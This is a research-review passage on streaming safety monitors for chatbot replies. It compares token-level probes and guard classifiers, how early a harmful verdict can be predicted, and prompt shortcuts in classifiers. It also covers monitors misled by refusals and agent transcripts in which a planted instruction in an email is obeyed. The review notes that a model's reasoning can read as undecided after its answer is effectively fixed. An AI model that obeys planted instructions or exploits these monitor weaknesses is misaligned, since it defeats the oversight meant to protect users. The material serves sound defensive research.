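The Ant Group team compared several losses using the same chatbot (Ling-3.0-flash), training data and kind of probe. This isolates the effect of the training method much better than comparing finished products does, though the team had to reconstruct its rivals' methods. The second column of the table shows F1 over eight tests of complete responses. The third shows the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen harmful token scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, averaged over three datasets with labels for parts of a response.

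| Loss | F1 on responses | Harmful token scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Copied labels, equal weights | 85.4 | 92.3 |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 86.5 | 94.8 |
| Kelp | 86.3 | 91.9 |
| SingProbe | 87.3 | 94.8 |

Weighting clearly helps classifiers locate the harm in a text. SingProbe's refinement locates it no better than the simpler weighting in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. SingProbe does lead by 0.8 points on whole responses, but a lead that small might disappear on a different set of tests.

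### Writing out a guess

All of these monitors reduce any prediction about the rest of the text to a single number. *FreoStream* adds a written prediction. When an ordinary streaming monitor flags a token, a second version of the same model writes a short summary of how the text will probably continue, reasons about the prefix and the summary together, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

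To train the second model, *FreoStream* cut responses off at random points and had GPT-4o write the reasoning and a summary of what would come next, using only the prefix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each summary with the real continuation, and *FreoStream* discarded poor matches and any reasoning that contradicted the correct label. This keeps bad guesses out of the training data, but it also removes texts whose endings GPT-4o failed to predict, such as those that change direction late. Because the second model learns from texts with predictable endings, it may be overconfident when the ending is hard to predict.

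Even so, it greatly reduced false stops. The team had GPT-4o answer four collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original monitor, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream, wrongly blocked 28.4% of the answers on average, while *FreoStream* blocked 7.2%. Without the written guess, the figure rose to 28.7%, so the guess accounts for practically all of the improvement. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers instead, false stops fell from 19.4% to 9.4%. Requiring a second opinion before blocking text inevitably lets more harmful text through, but in the GPT-4o tests the increase was only half a percentage point.

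The team also retrained the first monitor, and here its explanation is less convincing. It computes two *gradients*, the directions in which training would adjust the model. One, $g_s$, comes from token-level safety labels and the other, $g_r$, from the examples of written reasoning. It then keeps only the part of $g_r$ that lies along $g_s$:

$$g = g_s + c\,g_s, \qquad c = \frac{\langle g_r, g_s\rangle}{\|g_s\|^2 + \varepsilon}$$

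But this is just $(1+c)\,g_s$, so the reasoning examples can change the length of each training step, or reverse it if $c$ falls below −1, but they can't otherwise change its direction. The retrained monitor did catch more harmful replies, more likely because its safety labels came from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a much larger model than the monitor.

### Streaming against full-text guards

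Kavumba and colleagues collected F1 scores on six standard sets of responses, which show how much accuracy a service loses by using a streaming monitor. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter versions of three classifiers. Qwen3Guard is in its strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe.

| Test | Qwen3Guard-Gen, complete text | Qwen3Guard-Stream | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 87.2 | 85.0 | 83.3 |
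| SafeRLHF | 70.5 | 64.6 | 69.2 |
| BeaverTails | 86.6 | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| XSTest | 92.1 | 87.5 | 89.9 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 78.9 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Average | 83.6 | 80.4 | 81.9 |

Qwen's full-text guard matches or beats both its own streaming version and StreamGuard on every benchmark, with average leads of 3.2 and 1.7 points. The streaming version scores 4.6 points lower than the full-text guard on XSTest, where harmless responses use alarming words, but only 0.7 lower on BeaverTails. This is consistent with streaming monitors making most of their extra errors by flagging text that the rest of the response would have shown to be harmless. The gap is even larger on SafeRLHF, where there is no such obvious explanation.

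StreamGuard's lead of 1.5 points over Qwen3Guard-Stream is weak evidence that forecasting beats boundary detection, because the two monitors were built on different language models and trained on different data. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream also averages 81.0, which is better than the version twice its size. Comparing StreamGuard with the smaller version reduces the lead by more than a third.

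A streaming monitor can outperform a guard that reads the finished text if it has better information. In the Ant Group team's tests, SingProbe averaged 87.3, compared with 86.0 for Qwen3Guard-Gen, the best of the separate guards, although SingProbe scores each token without seeing the next. SingProbe reads the internal states of the chatbot it monitors, and these seem to make up for the missing text.

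## How much of the final verdict can be predicted after a tenth or a third of the text?

Given the first third of a chatbot reply, a classifier can usually predict the final verdict nearly as well as it can from the whole reply. The main evidence comes from Mishra and colleagues, who collected 41,944 replies from seven models, 3.66% of them harmful. They trained five classifiers on complete replies, then cut each of the 6,998 test replies at every tenth of its length and had the classifiers score the text up to each cut, together with the request.

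Given the first 30% of the reply, the classifiers reached about 85 to 95% of the AUPRC they reached with the full reply, and they improved more slowly after that. Four of the five made most of their improvement within the first 10%.

Those percentages are a little flattering, because most of the classifiers had a fairly high score before the reply began.

| Classifier | AUPRC, request alone | AUPRC, full reply | Share of the full score from the request alone |
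|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.052 | 0.885 | 6% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 55% |
| DeBERTa detector | 0.444 | 0.683 | 65% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 71% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 72% |

If LAYA reached 90% of its full score after 30% of the reply, it would have gained only 64% of what the reply could add. Llama Guard is the clearest case because it got almost nothing from the request. Its AUPRC was 0.78 at 30%, so the first 30% of the reply supplied 87% of the total gain. The rest of the reply still matters, because Llama Guard's score at 30% was 0.22 short of perfect, almost twice the shortfall at the end.

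A monitor built for early decisions might do better, since these classifiers were not trained on fragments. Mishra and colleagues also kept each classifier's threshold at the value that worked best for full replies, which makes precision and recall on short prefixes worse than they could be but doesn't affect AUPRC. Llama Guard flagged almost everything when it was given only the request.

Other features of the test make early prediction look easier than it would be in use. Nobody marked where the harm began, so some replies may already have been harmful 30% of the way through. Flagging those is boundary detection, which comes too late if the harm is irreversible. The researchers also didn't run a monitor that stops replies, so their curves leave out the false stops that add up over repeated checks. All the replies answered single requests and came from fairly small open models, with 2 to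 27 billion parameters.

### How far to trust the labels

One language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labelled the whole collection, including the test replies. To check it, two people labelled 1,050 of them.

| Who is compared | Same label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 and person 2 | 92.6% | 0.664 |
| Person 1 and Gemini | 95.4% | 0.825 |
| Person 2 and Gemini | 92.6% | 0.667 |

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance, which is high when nearly everything is harmless. One person called 15.3% of the replies harmful and the other 9.8%. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would still have agreed on 77.87% of replies. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually filled:

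$$\kappa = \frac{0.9257 - 0.7787}{1 - 0.7787} = 0.664$$

All three gave the same label to 948 of the 1,050 replies, but most of those were labelled harmless. The published totals imply that the two people agreed on only 93 of the 171 replies that at least one of them found harmful.

Gemini's labels therefore agree with people's about as well as people's agree with each other, which makes them a reasonable stand-in for one person's opinion. A classifier that scores 0.885 has learned to predict Gemini's labels specifically. The agreement found in the check may also not hold across the whole collection. Gemini called 15.5% of the checked replies harmful, over four times the rate in the collection, so they almost certainly weren't a simple random sample.

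Wrong labels matter less for the question of timing, because they count against a classifier whether it has read 30% of the reply or all of it. They probably lower its scores at every point without greatly affecting how those scores change as it reads more.

### Why so much shows early

In this collection, a reply counts as harmful if it complies with a malicious request. The first sentence usually shows whether it does, with something like "I can't help with that" or "Sure! Here is how". Much early prediction of harm therefore consists of recognising refusals, which works only if a model that starts to refuse keeps refusing.

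In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) ran a similar test on four *reasoning models*, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. For each request, they sampled eight trains of thought, cut each one off at 20%, 40% and so on of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. Four guard classifiers then labelled each answer as a refusal or not.

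Let $q$ be the share of refusals among the eight answers from one cut. The researchers averaged $4q(1-q)$, which is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. Fair coin tosses would average 0.875 rather than 1, because eight tosses often don't split evenly. After only 20% of the thinking, the average was below 0.2 for every model, and it fell further as more of the thinking was fixed.

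An average of 0.2 could arise if every prefix had a 6% chance of ending the less likely way, or if 23% of prefixes had even odds and the rest were already settled. A predictor that knew the exact odds would be wrong 6% of the time in the first case and 11% in the second. So after a fifth of the thinking, the lowest achievable error rate for predicting a refusal is at most about 11%.

Much of the outcome can be predicted even earlier. Ri and colleagues trained a probe to predict refusal from each model's internal state at the first token of its thinking. The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen refusal gets a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen compliant answer, so guessing scores 0.5. A classifier given only the first word as text did little better than guessing, so a monitor that reads only the text has to wait for more of it.

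A monitor that waits for more text may also be misled. In a sample of 500 requests, the model's thinking sometimes seemed to swing between refusing and helping. In about 74% of these swings, at least 95 of 100 sampled answers would already have gone the same way before the swing. In those cases, the model's answer was practically fixed while it wrote as if it were still deciding.

A probe can even predict a model's behavior before the model has written anything. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on a Llama model's internal state at the end of the request and let them abstain when their confidence was low. On a mixture of malicious and harmless requests, the probe predicted whether the model would refuse for about 83% of them, and over 90% of those predictions were correct. On two sets of questions that included unanswerable ones, it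 made predictions for only 15% and 44%. Across the paper's tests, the probes did slightly worse when the model's output was longer.

These results concern whether the model will refuse. A model that agrees to help may still give a harmless, vague or wrong answer, and these experiments don't show at what point that is determined. For instance, Ashok and May's probes failed to predict whether an answer would be correct, which depends on facts the model may not know.

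### A less settled picture

Other reasoning models seem harder to predict. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) studied models that had become less safe after further training on mathematics and science problems. They gave the models only harmful requests, cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had them answer from there. They then trained a probe to predict whether the answer would be safe.

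The probe's F1 for safe answers rose roughly linearly, from 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. The researchers conclude that reliable prediction takes about half of the reasoning. Scores also depended on how far ahead a probe had to predict. A probe trained to predict 50 sentences ahead scored 50 to 60 after 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, but only 35 to 40 after five sentences or fewer.

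This is consistent with the finding that little changes after the first 20%. Ri and colleagues estimated how settled the outcome was, which limits how well even the best possible predictor could do. Chan and colleagues measured how well one simple probe predicted the outcome. An outcome can be settled long before a particular probe can detect it. The models and requests also differed, and the outcome may well take longer to settle in a model that has lost part of its safety training.

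Predictions based on reading the text were even less accurate. On one set of requests, with the reasoning complete, the probe had an F1 of 69.1, compared with 52.1 for GPT-4.1-nano reading the words and 27.0 for random guessing at the correct rate. In a smaller test, seven computer science graduate students also did worse than the probe. Those who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they had picked up irrelevant cues such as length. The reasoning could also be misleading. In one case it included a statement that the request was illegal, but the model still fulfilled the request.

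### Harm that sounds friendly

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they haven't slept for three days because of an essay, and it replies, "You're doing brilliantly, keep going!" The reply is bad advice only because of what the person has just said. It contains no hostile words and no refusal or agreement to recognise.

*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor for this kind of implicit harm. It reads the chatbot's internal states and combines three scores: how likely harmful text is to start soon, how measured and supportive the reply looks, and how far it has drifted from safe replies to the same kind of request. The table gives AUROC on two test sets, one of conversations whose safety depends on context and one of personal advice.

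| Monitor | Conversations | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC, reading a Qwen model | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| AERIC, reading a Gemma model | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.683 | 0.822 |
| WildGuard | 0.686 | 0.678 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.490 | 0.371 |

These scores use the whole reply, and even then the best monitor ranks a harmful conversation above a harmless one only 72% of the time. An earlier score is unlikely to be better. The weakness is partly due to training, since AERIC was trained mainly on openly harmful text and had to transfer that to subtler cases. Forecasting alone did poorly on advice, with an AUROC of 0.687. Adding the score for supportive replies raised it to 0.843, probably because the forecaster had scored firm but sensible advice as dangerous.

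*AERIC* also reports early alarms, but for openly harmful requests. With the Qwen model, the monitor raised an alarm within eight tokens on 57.5% of 320 such requests, and within 64 tokens on 64.4%. The test counted alarms without checking whether the replies were harmful, so an alarm during a refusal counted as a success. Nearly nine in ten of these alarms came in the first eight tokens, when there was hardly any reply to judge, so the monitor may have been reacting largely to the request.

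### When several people write the ending

A chatbot's reply has one writer, whose internal state may already contain the outcome. The outcome of an argument between two people is harder to find in advance because each comment depends on what the other person has just written, and either of them can calm down or lose their temper.

In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) collected 1,270 discussions between Wikipedia editors. All of them began politely, and half ended in a personal attack. From the opening comment and the first reply, people predicted correctly 72% of the time whether a discussion would end in an attack, compared with 50% for guessing. Discussions that opened with a hedge, such as "I don't think" or "it seems", were more likely to stay civil than those that opened with a blunt question or with remarks aimed at the other person.

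The discussions average only 4.6 comments, so two comments are a large part of one, and 72% is low compared with the early results for chatbots. But the researchers deliberately made the task hard by pairing every discussion that went wrong with one from the same talk page that didn't, so the topic was little help in telling them apart. The requests that Mishra and colleagues used range from ordinary questions to plainly malicious ones, which makes a classifier's task much easier. Some of the difference between quarrels and chatbot replies must therefore come from how researchers chose the texts rather than from the number of writers.

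The 2018 task also required the prediction at a fixed point. In *Trouble on the Horizon*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) instead built a model that updates its forecast after every comment. They trained it first on a large number of unlabelled discussions to learn how people reply to one another, and then on a few thousand labelled ones to learn which discussions end in attacks. Its warning came, on average, three comments (about three hours) before the attack.

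Getting earlier warnings than that has been difficult. Developers usually train these models on each discussion as it stood just before its last comment. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, also trained on earlier, shorter versions of each discussion. With carefully labelled data, this gave earlier warnings but slightly lowered F1. With noisier data, it made performance much worse, because each wrong label affected several training examples instead of one.

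Newer language models predict only moderately better. When Tran and colleagues tested 13 models on debates from Change My View, the 2019 model got 62.8% right and the best newer one, Gemma2 9B, got 71.0%. The volunteers in the study by Kim and colleagues were about as accurate as Gemma2 9B. Perhaps many errors in predicting quarrels are unavoidable, but these results don't prove it, since people and models could be missing the same clues.

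Accuracy also doesn't measure how well a forecaster revises its predictions when the text changes direction. Gemma2 9B withdraws more false alarms than correct alarms, so its accuracy would rise by 1.8 percentage points if only its last forecast counted.

Tran and colleagues also gave the same model only the latest comment, without the rest of the discussion. Its accuracy fell by just 2.3 points, to 68.7%, but it became worse at choosing which alarms to withdraw. It withdrew correct alarms in 14.7% of discussions and false ones in only 10.0%, a net loss of 4.7 points, compared with a net gain of 1.8 when it also had the earlier comments. Presumably, without the earlier quarrel in its input, one calm comment was enough to cancel an alarm.

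### A third of what?

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil call the basic difficulty of live forecasting the *unknown horizon*. A discussion can end or turn hostile at any moment, so the forecaster never knows how much of it is left. The same is true of a chatbot's reply, so nobody can tell where the first 30% ends until the reply is complete.

A monitor can't follow a rule such as "decide after 30% of the text" when the text's final length is unknown. That point comes after 12 words in a 40-word refusal, but after 300 words in a 1,000-word set of instructions. The Streaming Content Monitor needed 18% of tokens on average, but that percentage could also be calculated only once the texts were finished. Reasoning is a partial exception because developers often limit its length in advance, which Chan and colleagues point out lets them choose roughly how far into the reasoning to apply a probe.

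Cutting texts by percentage may also make the verdict easier to predict. If refusals tend to be shorter than helpful answers, their first tenths are shorter too, so the length of a fragment helps predict how the reply will end. A live monitor that checks after 10 or 50 tokens doesn't have this information. Tests at fixed numbers of tokens, like those in *AERIC*, avoid this problem.

Averages can also hide the texts that change late. The test set used by Mishra and colleagues contains about 249 harmful replies. If ten of them looked harmless until the last tenth, a classifier that missed all ten at 30% would lose only four percentage points of recall. That loss is easy to overlook when the 95% confidence interval for Llama Guard's AUPRC runs from 0.84 to 0.93. The drop from 0.885 to 0.78 could mean either that every reply is slightly harder to judge at 30%, or that most are already as clear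 as they will ever be and a few cannot be judged yet. An operator would want to know which, because holding back a few doubtful replies causes much less delay than holding back all of them.

Chatbots answering single questions probably don't write many sentences like the one about the neighbour's tyres, so this collection may contain few late changes. Arguments between people probably contain more, judging by how often Gemma2 9B's alarms on Change My View were later reversed.

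## Do early classifiers read the response or guess from the prompt?

Some classifiers meant to judge a chatbot's reply rely mostly on the user's request. This *prompt shortcut* can make a monitor appear to detect harm early, because the request is complete before the reply begins, but it also makes the monitor stop harmless replies to alarming questions. Lenin and colleagues found the shortcut in an early version of their own classifier, HaloGuard 2.0, and tried to remove it through training.

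### Why training data reward the shortcut

A classifier can score well by guessing from the prompt whenever prompts predict the labels. In FineHarm, the dataset that Li and colleagues built, about 68% of the replies to harmful prompts are harmful, against fewer than 2% of the replies to harmless ones. A classifier that flagged every reply to a harmful prompt would get an F1 of 0.80 there without reading the replies. The link is even tighter in the data that Kavumba and colleagues used, where harmful replies come only from harmful prompts. Such data has no examples that would teach a monitor to detect harm in replies to harmless prompts, such as insults in a birthday toast.

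A classifier trained to score every token is even more likely to guess from the prompt. Lenin and colleagues label tokens safe until the harm begins and unsafe from then on. Their first training corpus had 144,721 harmful replies, and only 3,122 of them (2.2%) contained any harmless text before the harm. In the rest, the correct label was "unsafe" from the first token. At that point the classifier has seen the whole request but only one token of the reply, such as "The", so it has to rely on the request. The correct label almost never changes partway through a reply, so later tokens rarely require a different prediction.

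Most harmful replies in the corpus turn harmful near the start because many of them came from models with reduced safety training, which tend to start answering at once. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes the same *position bias* in safety datasets generally.

Tests can have this bias too. In the Qwen team's timing test, the marked harmful sentence is the first one in 91% of the 813 replies, according to a footnote by Kavumba and colleagues. A program that flagged the first token of every reply would therefore hit the marked sentence 91% of the time, compared with nearly 86% for the Qwen team's own monitor. Kavumba and colleagues prefer to count any stop up to the end of that sentence as on time, and by that measure the program would score 100%.

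To catch a classifier that flags the first token after every alarming request, a test needs plenty of harmless replies to such requests. Harmless replies in general would expose a classifier that flags everything, but might not expose this one.

### One request, two replies

Lenin and colleagues tested for the shortcut with 332 *matched pairs*, each made up of a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt. Because the prompt is the same, a classifier can't use it to tell the replies apart. The harmful reply turns harmful only partway through. For the question about getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, both replies might begin by explaining what a router's password is for. One then gives a working method, while the other suggests asking the neighbour for guest access.

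The table shows how the base classifier, which had learned only from the first corpus, handled the pairs.

| What the classifier stopped | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful reply | 46 | 13.9% |
| Both replies | 152 | 45.8% |
| Neither reply | 134 | 40.4% |
| Only the harmless reply | 0 | 0% |

The classifier never got a pair backwards by stopping the harmless reply and passing the harmful one. That would be a good sign in a very accurate classifier, but this one stopped 60% of the harmful replies and 46% of the harmless ones. If its verdicts on the two replies had been independent, it would have got about 61 pairs backwards. Something that the two replies have in common must therefore have driven most of its verdicts, and Lenin and colleagues conclude that this was the prompt.

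That inference is slightly too strong, because the two replies also share a topic and much of their vocabulary. The timing is further evidence that the classifiers guess from the prompt. On the harmful replies, the base classifier typically flagged the text 40 tokens before the harm began. In a later, intermediate version, 37.4% of the false stops on standard tests came within the first three tokens. At the first token, that version's score was 0.59 on harmless replies that it went on to stop and 0.24 on those that it let through, a gap that one token of the reply can hardly explain.

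The base classifier did use the replies a little. If it had used only the request, it would have given both replies in each pair the same label, but it flagged only the harmful reply in 46 pairs and never only the harmless one. A plausible explanation is that the request raised the score most of the way to the threshold, and harmful text in the reply pushed it over only when it was already close.

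False stops also have other causes. Lenin and colleagues found that classifiers reacted to "crack" as the name of a pastry and to "kill the lights", and stopped legitimate replies on sensitive subjects, such as defensive explanations of security flaws. More harmless training examples on sensitive subjects help with these errors. According to Lenin and colleagues, they don't stop classifiers from guessing from the prompt, because the prompt stops being a useful clue only when the training data includes both a harmful and a harmless reply to it.

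### Training the classifier to read

They therefore built a second, corrective corpus of 106,043 replies. Every harmless reply has a harmful counterpart that answers the same prompt in similar words and at similar length. About half of the harmful replies (51.2%) start harmlessly, with a caveat, an overview or a refusal. The researchers generated each harmless opening separately from its harmful continuation, so they knew exactly where the harm began.

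Two earlier attempts by Lenin and colleagues had gone wrong. In one, they relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding harmful counterparts. That halved the false-stop rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points, because the classifier began to treat entire topics as safe. In the other, the harmful and harmless replies in each pair came from different language models. Accuracy on the matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but the average F1 on six standard tests rose by only 0.16 points. They suspect that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the two models' writing styles. A high score on matched pairs therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is detecting harm.

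In the last step of the final recipe, the researchers trained a copy of the base classifier on the corrective corpus, then averaged its weights with the original's. The copy's scores had bunched together, so a single threshold separated harmful from harmless replies less well than it did for the original. In one early round, the copy's F1 was 69.1, below the base classifier's 72.8. Averaging kept most of the correction and restored the spread of the scores.

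The released model has an F1 of 83.6, compared with 72.8 for the base classifier, and made 912 false stops on the six tests, down from 1,465. The largest gains came on XSTest and WildGuardTest, where weakening the shortcut should help most because they consist mostly of harmless replies to alarming requests.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from reading the reply. The corrective corpus also targeted other weaknesses, such as innocent uses of alarming words. More importantly, the researchers chose its contents partly by studying the classifier's mistakes on the same six tests. They kept the test replies themselves out of the corpus, but training on the kinds of mistakes the classifier made on a test will probably raise its score on that test more than it improves the classifier elsewhere. They also tuned the stopping thresholds on these tests, but this matters little because F1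 was still 83.3 when they tuned on one half of each test and measured on the other.

Averaging can raise F1 while catching less of the harm that starts midway through a reply. In another early round, the equal average had an F1 of 81.0 and caught 47.6% of this harm, while the corrected copy alone had an F1 of 76.3 and caught 72.6%. An operator who worries about long replies that turn harmful late should prefer the copy, although it scores lower on the standard tests.

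Results on the matched pairs may somewhat overstate how well any corrected classifier performs. Lenin and colleagues finalized the pairs before generating the corrective corpus and kept their prompts out of the training data, but the same pipeline produced the pairs and the corpus, so a corrected classifier may benefit from having learned the pipeline's style. The base classifier had no such advantage, and its 13.9% might have been somewhat higher on replies from ordinary use.

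The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 still has some of the original problem. Its training data label only whole replies, so outside English it learns to treat every harmful reply as harmful from the first token.

### Tests with harmless openings

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* introduces *SingStreamBench*, a six-tier benchmark that tests monitors on replies whose harmfulness is hard to predict from the request and the opening.

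| Tier | Request | Reply | What a good monitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary test request | Its original reply | Judges it as usual |
| 1 | Harmful | Refusal | Stays silent |
| 2 | Ordinary test request | Harmless opening that continues harmlessly | Stays silent |
| 3 | Ordinary test request | Background or a disclaimer, then harm | Waits for the harm, then fires |
| 4 | Background text, then the request | Harmful | Fires despite the extra text |
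| 5 | Several harmless questions and a harmful one | Harmless text, then harm | Waits for the harm, then fires |

A language model located each onset by judging the first sentence, then the first two together, and so on until it rated the text unsafe. This avoids asking whether an isolated word is harmful. The core set has 210 examples that people checked, and a larger set has 2,428.

The next table gives the percentage chance that a randomly chosen harmful token scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The last three monitors are the Ant Group team's probes, which differ only in their loss functions.

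| Monitor | SingStreamBench | Larger set | FineHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters | 86.8 | 84.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 billion | 89.0 | 85.3 | 95.4 |
| Probe, equal weights | 91.8 | 90.4 | 94.7 |
| Probe, *Constitutional Classifiers++* weights | 95.3 | 93.4 | 95.6 |
| SingProbe | 96.0 | 92.9 | 95.5 |

All five monitors score within a point of each other on FineHarm, and SingProbe and the larger Qwen monitor have the same score. On SingStreamBench, those two are more than nine points apart. A monitor's scores on the two benchmarks are not strictly comparable, because FineHarm counts words such as "the" as harmless even in the middle of a harmful sentence. Comparing different monitors on the same benchmark avoids this problem.

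The lower scores don't prove that the Qwen monitors judge the prompt. The monitors might be flagging refusals, or a disclaimer might be delaying their flags, and an average over six tiers doesn't show which. The Ant Group team also designed the benchmark and the winning probe, and trained its probes on harmful requests with both harmful replies and refusals. That training may explain much of the five-point lead that even the equal-weight probe has over the larger Qwen monitor.

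*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also used human annotators, who marked the harmful words in 300 replies from standard tests, chosen because the harmful part was easy to locate. The researchers then compared the first marked word with the point where each monitor would have cut the reply off. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor cut replies off near the beginning far more often than harm began there. The researchers' own monitor, which tracks features inside a full-text guard that are more active on harmful texts, matched the annotated positions much better.

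They compared only the overall spread of positions, and a monitor could match that spread while stopping some replies too early and others too late. They also attribute premature stops more to single alarming words than to the request. In some of their examples, Qwen3Guard-Stream fired wrongly even when it received the reply without the prompt. Premature stops therefore suggest that a monitor is reacting to something other than the harm, though not always to the request.

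### Monitors that flag refusals

A refusal is the simplest case in which the request is harmful and the reply is not. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, studied refusals by *agents*, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search. A user might ask an agent to find out where a neighbour works, then draft a complaint to the employer, then send it under a false name. In a harmful transcript, the agent complies. The researchers made three *refusal twins* of each of 548 harmful transcripts, with each twin identical to the original until the agent declines.

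The researchers had language models monitor these transcripts. They told some to rate how malicious the tasks in the conversation were, taken together, and others to rate only the agent's latest action, though these saw the same conversation. They set the alarm threshold so that at most 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts would trigger it.

When told to rate the tasks, nine of ten models flagged 82 to 99% of the twins in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. All but the smallest of the nine rated the refusal message itself between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 for suspicion. When told to rate the action instead, the models flagged far fewer of these twins, but most still flagged 28 to 48%.

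Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on its purpose. An operator looking for abusive users would want to see a conversation in which someone asked for something harmful and the agent declined. But if the flag halts the agent, it interrupts one that was behaving well, so Pramod and colleagues count it as a false positive.

In a second set of transcripts, a third party had planted a malicious instruction in something the agent read, such as an email. The agent obeyed it in some transcripts and ignored it in others. A monitor that rated the tasks was hardly better than guessing at telling the two groups apart, with an AUROC of 0.52. The same model reached 0.985 when it rated the agent's actions. Since every transcript contained a malicious instruction, only the agent's behaviour could separate the groups, just as only the replies could separate the matched pairs.

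Refusals can also mislead a classifier in the opposite direction. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that classifiers from six families tend to take refusal-like wording as a sign of safety, whatever else the reply contains.

### When the request is good evidence

A monitor often can't judge whether a response is harmful without seeing the request. As Lenin and colleagues point out, whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for. A forecaster needs the request even more, because it has to predict text that doesn't exist yet.

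Bayes' rule shows how the two should combine. Let $H$ mean that the finished reply is harmful, $x$ the request and $y$ the reply so far. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid x, y)}{P(\text{not } H \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(H \mid x)}{P(\text{not } H \mid x)} \times \frac{P(y \mid x, H)}{P(y \mid x, \text{not } H)}$$

A monitor can use the prompt to estimate the odds that a response will be harmful, then multiply those odds by a factor that reflects the response so far. If the monitor is mostly guessing from the prompt, that factor stays close to 1, so the response barely changes the estimate.

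For the seven models that Mishra and colleagues tested, at least 93% of the replies to malicious prompts were safe, so the odds of harm before reading a reply are at most 7 to 93. If "Sure! Here is how" is 20 times as common at the start of harmful replies to such prompts as at the start of harmless ones, seeing it raises the odds to at most 140 to 93, a 60% chance of harm. If "I can't help with that" is one-twentieth as common in harmful replies as in harmless ones, seeing it lowers the chance to at most 0.4%. Using the prompt to set the starting odds improves the forecast at every point in the reply and doesn't cause a false stop by itself.

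However, the starting odds have to match how often the chatbot gives harmful replies. A monitor that learned them from FineHarm would start at about 68% after a harmful prompt, not 7%. After "Sure! Here is how", it would then put the probability of harm at 98% when 60% is justified. Developers fill training sets with harmful replies because they need examples, so a monitor trained on them can easily overestimate how common such replies are in actual use.

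Some early alarms that look like mistakes may be sound forecasts. The Ant Group team took 500 requests, each with the still harmless opening of a reply, and recorded SingProbe's score at the last word of the opening. The chatbot then continued each opening eight times. About 2% of the continuations were harmful where the score had been lowest, and 43% where it had been highest. The scores can't have reflected harmful text in the openings, because there was none, but they may well have reflected the requests, since the experiment didn't separate the request from the opening. Even at the highest scores, 57% of the continuations were harmless, so stopping there would usually have been wrong.

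A second experiment came closer to holding the request's influence constant. The team picked 16 openings for which three to five of the first eight continuations had been harmful, so the requests all carried similar risk. The chatbot wrote 24 different 64-token passages from each opening, then eight continuations of each passage. When the team discarded the half of the passages with the highest scores, the share of harmful continuations fell from about 76% to 53%, while discarding half at random changed almost nothing. Here the score must have depended on what the chatbot had just written. Some of those passages may already have contained harm, and in those cases the probe was detecting harm rather than predicting it.

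Stopping a reply based on the request alone is much harder to justify. With a 7% chance of harm, it is worthwhile only if letting a harmful reply through is more than 13 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. That may be true of requests for seriously dangerous instructions, but surely not of requests for rude birthday cards. The chance of harm also varies from one request to another. When Mishra and colleagues gave their classifiers only the request, all five would have blocked more harmless replies than harmful ones.

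Operators can block certain requests by screening them before the chatbot writes anything. HaloGuard 2.0 is designed to run after a classifier that does this, so it mostly receives replies to requests that have already passed a check. If it classifies the request again, it is likely to miss the same harmful requests as the first classifier, and it can also block harmless replies to requests that the first classifier rightly allowed.

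## How does negation mislead early prediction?

Negation causes different problems for an early predictor depending on whether it comes before or after the harmful words. In "Nobody ought to let his tyres down", it comes before them, so a monitor that reaches "tyres down" has already processed the negation and only has to interpret it correctly. In "Our neighbour steals from nobody", the text looks like an accusation until the last word, so no monitor could detect the negation at "steals from".

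### Scope and position

A negation applies to part of its sentence, which linguists call its *scope*. In "Tom isn't a thief, but he is a liar", the scope covers only "a thief". In "I don't think Tom is a thief or a liar", it covers both insults. A classifier that only checked for negative words would treat the two sentences alike. Negation can also turn praise into an insult, so a monitor can't lower its score every time a negation appears.

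| Sentence | What the words before the negation suggest | Final judgement where accusations are banned |
|---|---|---|
| Our neighbour never steals from his customers | Nothing yet | Harmless |
| Our neighbour steals from none of his customers | An accusation | Harmless |
| Our neighbour is never honest with his customers | Nothing yet | Harmful |
| Our neighbour is honest with none of his customers | Praise | Harmful |

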